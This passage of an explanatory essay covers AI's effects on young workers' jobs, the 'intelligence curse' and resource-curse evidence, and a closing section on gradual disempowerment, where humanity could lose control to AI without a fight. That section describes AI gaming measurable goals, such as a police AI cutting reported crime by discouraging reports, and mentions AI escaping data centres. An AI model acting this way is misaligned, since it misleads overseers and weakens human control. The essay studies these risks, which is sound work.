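Low unemployment could hide people who have given up looking for work, but there is little sign that their number is growing. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year before. If all of those people were counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 per cent. But the number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November.

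If AI were displacing people on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix changed at much the same pace in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as in the early years of computers and the internet, according to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025). Their data stop in 2025, and figures for the whole economy can obscure harm to a small group of workers.

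### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of such trouble comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work language models could do.

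From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 young people in those jobs for every 100 at the start. There were 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

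Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and dismissals mattered little.

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks for them, rather than mainly for help. One possible reason is that language models learn from textbooks and written procedures, which also supply most of what a new graduate knows, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. But AI can favour juniors. At Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, senior executives fell from half of the staff to a tenth in five years, and its founder told the Los Angeles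 Times that AI tools let the company hire junior people instead.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the 19 per cent figure is not an estimate of AI's effect. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need a degree, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller gap is a better measure of AI's effect if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, while the larger one is better if a degree mostly teaches what AI can now do.

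Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by 30 points on the same measure, so nearly half of the fall only reversed the earlier rise.

The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, at about 2 points compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The finding is therefore fairly solid for office work, but it can't safely be applied to the whole economy.

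### Is remote work to blame?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have mistaken the effect of working from home for the effect of AI. A junior employee at home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so hiring one is a worse investment. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

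Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, drawn from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI alone, one standard deviation more exposure to it (roughly the typical difference between occupations) went with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. The figure for remote work alone was 1.7 points. When they considered the two together, the figure for remote work fell only to 1.4 points, while the figure for AI fell to 0.4.

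The Harvard economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the timing also favours remote work as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The fall began in early 2022, and the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. In their own comparison, adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found that employment grew more slowly for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work cannot easily explain.

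Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. An AI exposure score is a guess about what a technology can do, and testing an imprecise measure alongside a precise one tends to understate the imprecise measure's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that random error in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But the simulation does not cover systematic error, such as a score that misjudges what newer models can do.

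Their main measure, the junior share of hiring, would also miss any effect that hit junior and senior workers equally. This may matter, because a study of 110 economies found that advertisements for exposed jobs fell after ChatGPT's release, with no significantly larger fall for junior posts, according to Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*

Remote work is a better explanation than AI for why junior hiring began to fall, but it is less clear why remote work would have kept widening the gap in the ADP data until mid-2026.

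### Graduates who find other work

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government household survey to look for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026. Among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study, 7.3 per cent were unemployed. The summer rate had varied between 6.3 and 7.8 per cent since 2022, according to the Argentine news report *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (Infobae, 2026). Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not officially count as unemployed.

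This is compatible with the ADP figures. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café is not in an exposed job, but is not unemployed either. They have lost some of the value of their degree but are far from economically useless. The household survey also includes few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu think that 2026 may be the first year companies used AI widely enough for an effect to show up, and that later graduates could fare worse.

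EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) points out that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young Americans without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. That suggests at least part of the problem is a weak market for young workers in general. In the euro area, youth unemployment reached 15.1 per cent in early 2026, 0.6 points above its 2023 average. The European Central Bank says the evidence does not yet support blaming AI or remote work specifically, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

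Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors. This result is worse for workers than Rost and Stephany had predicted, because they thought firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which each manager imagined a lasting need for extra staff. Half read that the work was standardised and half that it required judgement. When the work required judgement, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale. This suggests that juniors are vulnerable because of the tasks they do, which firms could change. But the managers were answering a questionnaire, and they may hire differently when they have a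 real vacancy.

### Adoption and output

Adoption figures show how far AI has spread, but not whether it helps workers or replaces them. In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so a jump at that point may come from the new wording. A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that surveys of workers find much wider use, approaching 50 per cent.

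The median firm's monthly spending on AI per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most, Infobae reports. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company has money for both software and staff.

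Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. People may still have to decide what to build and check that it works, or much of the extra code may not be very useful. Either way, counting lines of code would greatly overstate how much of a programmer's job AI has taken over.

AI that helps workers and AI that is starting to replace them can produce the same job market figures for years. If a tool lets five junior analysts do the work of six, the firm may skip its next hire. The tool has made the five more productive, but a young person looking for a job finds no vacancy. The difference becomes clear later. If the tool mainly helps analysts, cheaper analysis should eventually bring in more clients and more hiring. If it is replacing them, the firm will go on to need four analysts, then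 two, and their pay will tend to fall.

### Pay and the labour share

So far, there is little sign of that pressure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in exposed jobs. The economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent fall in new workers' pay in exposed jobs, but did find lower pay in jobs suited to remote work, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting* (2026).

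Lambert and Schindler cite one contrary study from 2025, in which Azar and colleagues found that average wages at exposed firms had fallen by 4.5 per cent and junior starting wages by 6.3 per cent.

None of these studies tests the prediction directly, because AI can usually do only part of an exposed job. In Restrepo's model, a group's pay is certain to fall only once all its tasks have been automated. Both optimists and pessimists should expect steady pay in jobs that are half automated.

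The labour share is the most direct measure of how much an economy depends on human work, but none of the employment studies above measures it. It fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year in the US between 1987 and 2019, before language models could have affected it, so a further fall at that pace would be weak evidence of an effect from AI.

Recent figures give some reason to check the official data on the labour share when they appear, but are not yet evidence of a fall. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, the smallest rise in almost six years, while inflation was above 2 per cent. Employment grew by about half a per cent. If output, pay and employment all grew at these rates for a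 full year, the labour share would fall by about 1.5 points, five times its earlier pace. But one quarter's growth is a poor guide to a whole year's, and hourly wages leave out benefits such as health insurance.

### Will new work make up for the losses?

After earlier waves of automation, people moved into work that had not existed before. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research showing that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Esposito and Zhang, who wrote the paper, both work for micro1, an AI company.

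They argue that statistics record job losses sooner than new jobs. When an established company cuts staff, payroll figures show it almost at once. Someone who uses AI to start a business may work alone for years, and appears in those figures only after hiring an employee. As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year in the US, while existing firms lost nearly a million. This comparison favours new firms, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. But many of the jobs lasted, and by 1998 firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers.

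In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts the hours firms hire by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years. US data up to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to AI and the jobs its firms create or cut. The model predicts this, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

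There are early signs of new businesses and hiring. Studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite find that people are starting 10 to 20 per cent more businesses in industries where AI can help found them. Investment in AI has also increased hiring in factories and construction, though some of those jobs may end once construction is finished. But other research they cite suggests that start-ups built around AI may employ fewer people and prefer senior ones, so more new businesses may not bring many jobs for the young workers who are missing out now.

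It is too early to say whether new occupations will make up for the losses. On Esposito and Zhang's timetable, a dip that began when AI tools started to spread in 2023 should be over by about 2030. If hours worked were still falling well after that, while the economy grew and new businesses hired few people, slow statistics would be a much less plausible explanation.

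## Would people who are not needed as workers keep political power

If human work lost most of its value, many people would depend on money that governments collected from the owners of machines and redistributed. Voters can insist on such payments today, but Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that they may not be able to for long, because much of ordinary people's influence comes from governments and companies needing their work.

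### Why rulers invest in people

Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or revolting. If spending $150,000 on a child's schooling leads her to pay $400,000 more in tax as an adult, even a government that cared nothing for her would want to fund it. It would have a similar reason to provide roads, fair courts and free speech, which also make people more productive. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry because an unhappy programmer could leave for a competitor.

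AI that can replace workers would remove the financial reason to pay for schooling. If companies earned their money from AI, and governments earned theirs by taxing those companies, the same schooling might bring in only $20,000 of extra tax. Drago and Laine argue that nobody with power would gain by paying for schools, even if, as some people expect, parents always want human teachers. People without wages would also find it harder to make demands, since they would have little money and could not threaten to strike. And if machines replaced soldiers and officials too, rulers would have less reason to fear a revolt.

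The argument is convincing about governments' financial incentives but less so about pressure from voters. A government with no financial reason to fund schools may still fund them because parents vote. Part of Drago and Laine's reply is that states compete, so a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind. Suppose two economies could each grow by 20 per cent a year, but one gives up two percentage points of growth a year to pay for such an income. After 20 years it would be nearly 30 per cent smaller than its rival, which might matter in a war. But it would also be 27 times its original size, and paying everyone the original average income would take less than 4 per cent of its output. The payments would take a smaller share of output as the economy grew, so the harder question is whether the people in charge would have any reason to make them.

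### What oil did to politics

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, come closest to the situation that Drago and Laine describe, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's income. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than one would expect from their wealth, a pattern known as the "resource curse".

The resource curse does not affect all resource-rich countries equally. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue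 that rulers spend on welfare when they fear for their own survival, which would mean Omanis got hospitals because their ruler had reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect on a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising.

Omanis gained healthcare but little say in how their country was run, and a study of many countries links oil to less democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared fuel exports, as a share of the economy, with democracy scores five years later, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. After adjusting for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the earlier democracy score, it found that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Mineral exports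 had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This difference supports the analogy with AI, because farming employs many people and brings the state little direct income.

Oil might harm democracy in three ways. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can pay for more police and soldiers. Its economy can also grow without the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three explanations, and each could apply to a government that relied on income from AI.

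In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) object that such studies may mistake the cause. A country might depend on oil and lack democracy for the same reason, such as a history of weak government that kept other industries away. Ross's result is vulnerable to this objection, because oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he accounted for lasting differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo also accounted for such differences, using data going back to 1800, and did not find that natural resources made countries less democratic.

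Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that there was little oil income to study for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross use Haber and Menaldo's data and methods but allow the effect of oil to change around 1980, and they find a strong effect after that date. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

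This is a good reply, but it also limits what we can learn about AI from oil. Oil started to hold back democracy when the profits went to governments, while the profits from AI go mainly to private companies. The closest parallel would be a state that took over its AI companies or lived by taxing them. The best-supported finding is also fairly narrow. Ross's later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships.

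The evidence on established democracies is more encouraging. In Ross's model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 oil countries with similar countries that had no oil boom. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic before did not. A study of 1,255 leaders, described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, found that giant oil discoveries made leaders harder to remove only where democracy was weak.

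Some poorer countries have also escaped this pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Swenson and Schmoll find that Guyana's huge recent oil discoveries have not transformed its politics as the theory predicts, though the country has had oil income for only a few years.

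### Norway, Alaska and Botswana

Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Alaska became a US state in 1959, nine years before prospectors found its largest oil field, so it already had an elected legislature and independent courts when the oil money arrived.

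Even so, Alaskans could not fully protect the yearly dividend they received from the oil fund. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. This happened in a democracy, where most of the people who lost money could vote. They still received a dividend, but its size was now decided in each year's budget.

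Both places still needed workers, so these cases do not show that democracy can survive without them. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of Norway's economy, compared with 46 per cent of Kuwait's, according to Ross. Botswana is a better example for optimists. It was the most mineral-dependent country on Ross's list, at 35 per cent, and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. But Botswana also needs miners, nurses and soldiers. No democratic government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people's work.

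### How people won the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century mainly to prevent revolution. Handing out money would have been simpler, but workers had reason to doubt that the payments would continue once the danger had passed. This commitment problem can also lead states to war.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 20 a year to workers, and the elite can hand over 100 in any year when a revolt is possible. If workers can organise a revolt only one year in ten, these payments average 10 a year, so workers do better to revolt when they get the chance. Giving them the vote prevents this, because they can then set taxes every year. If they could revolt one year in four, the payments would average 25, and the elite could keep the peace without sharing power. In this model, workers get the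 vote when they can threaten a revolt, but too rarely for the payments to match what a revolution would bring them.

Other explanations focus on states' need for soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. *The Intelligence Curse* gives a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people, and power spread more widely. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power as bronze did, if a few people controlled them and did not need an army.

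*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread, and that automation could reverse this effect by making workers less valuable. Elites would then have less reason to accept democracy. They would also have more to lose from it, because people without wages would demand more radical redistribution. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the normal form of government again.

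But even if elites no longer had their original reasons for granting the vote, they could still find it hard to take away. In 1830 a British government could keep workers from voting by doing nothing, but today it would have to cancel elections and get officials, judges and soldiers to go along with it. As in the argument about coups, advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation, but only if the government had already put machines in those jobs.

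Ideas have also shaped political rights without much force behind them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although women did not serve as soldiers and were not about to overthrow the government. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when only about one person in five could read. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. These cases are hard to explain if votes simply follow from military or economic usefulness.

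*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but argues that incentives shape societies more in the long run. Even a small change in risk could matter a great deal over decades. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly risk rises to 3 per cent, that chance falls to about 22 per cent. Nobody knows how much the loss of paid work would raise the risk, but even a fragile democracy might have decades to protect itself.

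### The case of pensioners

Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to offend them. Since 2011 Britain's policy has been to raise the state pension by at least 2.5 per cent a year, and by more if prices or average earnings rise faster. Rich democracies also support people who will never be able to work because of a disability. Both policies show that governments sometimes help people without expecting to profit from it.

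However, pensioners live in a country that still needs workers. Those workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves and would otherwise have to support their own parents. They could also strike if a government abolished elections. The owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to expect to depend on a universal income one day.

People without work would be stronger than today's pensioners in one respect, because they could be nearly the whole electorate. A party that promised to stop paying 95 per cent of voters could not win a fair election. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that people can keep political power without working while elections remain fair, but much weaker evidence about whether elections would stay fair if nobody's work mattered.

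### Which protections would last?

A law passed today would bind future governments only if somebody could enforce it. The owners of AI might promise to share their wealth, as nineteenth-century elites might have promised money, and then stop sharing it once they had nothing to fear. Each of the main proposals needs different people to agree to it, and people could lose each in a different way.

| Protection | Who has to agree | How people could lose it |
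|---|---|---|
| Universal income | A majority in parliament | A later parliament cuts it |
| Tax on AI capital | Parliament, and enough other countries to stop companies moving | Companies leave or win exemptions |
| Public fund that owns part of the AI industry | Parliament, and either the present owners or taxpayers who buy them out | A government spends the fund on something else |
| Shares or compute that each person owns | The same people | Owners sell, or courts stop protecting them |
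| AI that works with people instead of replacing them | Developers and their customers | Full automation becomes cheaper |

A universal income is the simplest of these to set up but the easiest to cut, as Alaska's cuts to its much smaller dividend show. Putting it in a constitution would help protect it, provided the courts could still enforce their rulings. It would also need funding, and most governments now rely heavily on taxing wages.

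The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments in an economy with AGI could at first tax what people consume instead of what they earn. If AI systems later used most of the economy's output themselves, governments would have to tax the systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a resource that grows. Suppose a country's AI systems are worth 100 and grow by 10 per cent a year. A government that takes 10 per cent each year will collect 10 a year for ever. One that takes 5 per cent will collect only 5 at first but more than 10 a year after about 15 years, though voters who need money immediately might not want to wait.

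A country's ability to tax capital also depends on what other countries do. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies' profits. In January 2025 Donald Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. A country that already hosted the data centres would have more leverage, because moving them is slow and expensive. But companies could still build the next ones elsewhere.

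People who are given capital might keep it longer than they would keep an income. Rich owners also need courts to protect their property, so they might hesitate to support a government that confiscated everybody else's. But people can also lose property by selling it. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, though it would also stop people from raising money in an emergency.

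Equal shares would not stay equal even if nobody sold them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely, until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors own almost everything. According to an announcement of the essay reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, such inequality used to correct itself. As owners built up capital, workers became the scarce resource, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. This would no longer happen if machines could fully replace workers.

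Suppose two families start with equal wealth that earns 10 per cent a year. One spends a tenth of its income and reinvests the rest, while the other spends half. After 50 years the first family will be more than six times as rich as the second, and after 100 years about 42 times as rich. Distributing wealth equally at the start would therefore not be enough to keep it equal, and Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution.

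Their forecast is less certain than this arithmetic, because it holds only if machines replace people almost completely and large fortunes survive taxes, quarrelling heirs and gifts to charity for generations. Even the second family would be about 130 times as rich after 100 years as at the start. It could live extremely well but might have very little political influence if the first family could outspend it 42 to 1 on lobbying and campaigns.

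### Drago and Laine's programme

Drago and Laine think redistribution alone would be unstable, so they want to keep people useful for as long as possible. Their programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Better defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and misaligned AI would avert disasters that might lead governments to put all AI under central control. Developers would diffuse AI by building tools that make people more productive, including cheap models they can run themselves. Governments would strengthen democracy by reforming campaign finance, fighting corruption and making courts and parliaments faster.

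The second part gives companies a reason to cooperate, at least while a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Drago and Laine admit that this period will end, but they hope to extend it so that full automation does not arrive within a single election cycle. In April 2025 they estimated that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably complete month-long software tasks. The length of task that AI could do was then doubling every seven months, so their estimate implies about 12 doublings. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute found for hacking tasks, 12 doublings would take less than five years. People could still add judgement and local knowledge that such tests leave out, but the programme may have less time than its designers expected.

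In the longer term, Drago and Laine imagine each person having an AI agent that shares their tastes and knowledge and earns money for them. The state would tax the person instead of the agent, so it would again depend on its citizens for revenue. This would restore the incentive that the curse removes, but only if the agents could do work that a company's own AI could not do more cheaply. If the person's knowledge added nothing, competition would push the agent's earnings down to the cost of its compute. The income would then go to whoever owned the compute, which would make the plan another form of broad capital ownership.

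They also want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property. A ban would be fairly easy to pass now, while no company depends on an AI director. It would be harder to keep if countries without a ban grew faster. A human director could also get around it by approving whatever an AI system recommended.

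## Can humanity lose control without a fight?

A director who approves whatever an AI system recommends still has the job but no longer makes the decisions, even though nobody has taken anything by force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity. In their account, people hand over one task after another, usually for good reasons, until they can no longer change where society is going. No AI system has to plot against people or escape from a data centre for this to happen. The paper came out in January 2025, and a revised version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

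Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar decline in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), calling it "going out with a whimper". He worried that AI would become very good at reaching measurable goals. A police force's AI, for example, might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. As such systems ran more of society, the official figures would keep improving while people lost the ability to tell what was really happening. Kulveit and his co-authors also explain why society has served people fairly well until now, and why AI could change that.

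### Being needed

Their explanation starts with the claim that economies and governments mostly work in people's interests. As evidence, *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to longer lives and greater wealth, while accepting that the same systems also produce wars and pollution. People keep these systems working for them partly through explicit control, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them, an idea also found in Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

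AI could weaken both kinds of influence, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to the economy and culture as well as the state.

In the economy, workers can refuse to make something harmful and customers can refuse to buy it. Workers lose that power when machines do the work, and customers lose some of theirs if their wages fall. Managers also have a reason to let AI decide what to build and where to invest. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose share price plummets after the board overrules its AI, because the AI had a far better strategy.

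Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who own capital would still receive the income from machines and could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might leave them little to save, and governments could tax the rest.

A co-author of the paper replied online that collecting money in someone's name is different from letting that person decide how to use it. Britain's tax office works in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it does. A reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers peacefully, since Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded. Davidson has the better argument about the economy. Owners might well stop monitoring how AI earns their money, but they can start again as long as courts enforce their property rights. This protects only a minority,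 though, because most people own little.

### One firm, three sensible decisions

Suppose a company sells chairs for $100 that cost $95 to make. Its managers let an AI system choose whom to hire, and because the new staff suit their jobs better, each chair costs $4 less to make. The company then hands over purchasing and saves another $4 a chair, because the system can negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once. Finally it hands over strategy and saves $4 more, because the system predicts demand better than the managers do. Its rivals do the same, and competition brings the price down to $88. The company earns $5 a chair, as it did at the start.

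The managers now want to make some of these decisions themselves again, while their rivals carry on as before.

| Decisions the managers take back | Cost of a chair | Profit on a chair at $88 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $83 | $5 |
| Strategy | $87 | $1 |
| Strategy and purchasing | $91 | –$3 |
| All three | $95 | –$7 |

The company could have refused any one of the handovers and survived, but taking back all three would bankrupt it. The table also leaves out how hard it would be to start again. The recruiters have left, nobody at the company knows the suppliers, and the suppliers' AI systems may write contracts that only another machine has time to read. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) treats this loss of skill as a cause of further delegation. Institutions delegate work because people are slow, and people who no longer practise get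 worse at it, which makes it even harder to justify giving the work back to them.

Most firms would probably not replace their managers in one step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working alone will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams perform better but their work fits human values less well, important work could drift away from what people value while people still do part of it.

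No single firm in the chair industry can profitably stop, but a law that bound all of them would let the price return to $100, and each firm would again earn $5 a chair. Britain made a similar rule in 1833, when it banned children under nine from most textile mills. A mill owner who stopped employing them while his competitors continued would have lost money. Foreign firms could still sell chairs for $88, but a tariff of about 14 per cent would cancel their advantage.

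Regulation can therefore survive competition. Davidson adds that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that AI could help them reach agreements. But the paper's defenders have two good replies. The parties may not agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, even when everyone would benefit. And some leaders might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, which would pressure everyone else to make the same deal. A rule about chairs also works only if the government can tell who is really making the decisions.

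### Who makes the culture?

For most of history, a culture could last only if its members stayed alive and did enough work to support themselves. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. If machines did all the work, a culture that was bad for people could spread without this disadvantage. Davidson, who disagrees with much of the paper, thinks this is a great point.

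AI systems could write most songs and news stories, choose who sees them, and be the companions people discuss them with. Even a media company that intended no harm might tell its system to maximise viewing time. The system would then learn what holds people's attention, and viewers' tastes might gradually adapt to what they watched.

Davidson replies that people will still be the customers. If they have most of the money, their demand will shape what AI produces. People harmed by addictive content will also visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well.

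The weakness in this reply is that culture shapes what customers want. One of the paper's co-authors gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who influence right-wing debate in the United States through anonymous social media accounts, despite having almost no economic power. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. But an owner trying to make money may not care how the content affects its audience.

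A more encouraging argument is that extra money may soon stop making content more engaging. The French court read Voltaire, one commenter wrote, because no writer who supported the aristocracy was as witty. With AI, every side could produce witty content, so groups that wanted people to keep control might compete successfully even with 1 per cent of the resources. This argument seems plausible for a single article or video. It is less reassuring if an AI system also decides which articles and videos people see, or if people hear the opposite view every day from a companion they trust.

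### From one system to the others

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture in turn shapes economic and political behaviour. For example, a company run largely by AI might get rich and pay for films that make human oversight look old-fashioned. Voters who agreed might then elect a government that relaxed the rules on the company.

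Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't keep each other healthy, since they start out that way. The answer depends on how strongly they affect each other. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by 5 points on a 100-point scale in each of the economy, culture and politics, and each system passes on part of its total loss to each of the other two. If it passes on a quarter, people eventually lose 10 points in every system. If it passes on 45 per cent, they lose 50. At half or more, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether influence behaves this simply.

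Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička thinks they treat technology as the main actor and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the example, when each system passes on 45 per cent, the final loss falls from 50 points to 10 if protests and new laws win back 4 points for every 10 that a system has lost.

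Jedlička also argues that expecting advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If he is right, people are unlikely to lose control without a fight, though they might lose it after one. He makes clear that his historical cases are only analogies, and they don't show that resistance would be strong enough. People also have to notice a loss of influence before they can resist it, and they might miss a slow change in who drafts their laws, even though they would probably notice mass unemployment.

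### When is a loss permanent, and when is it a catastrophe?

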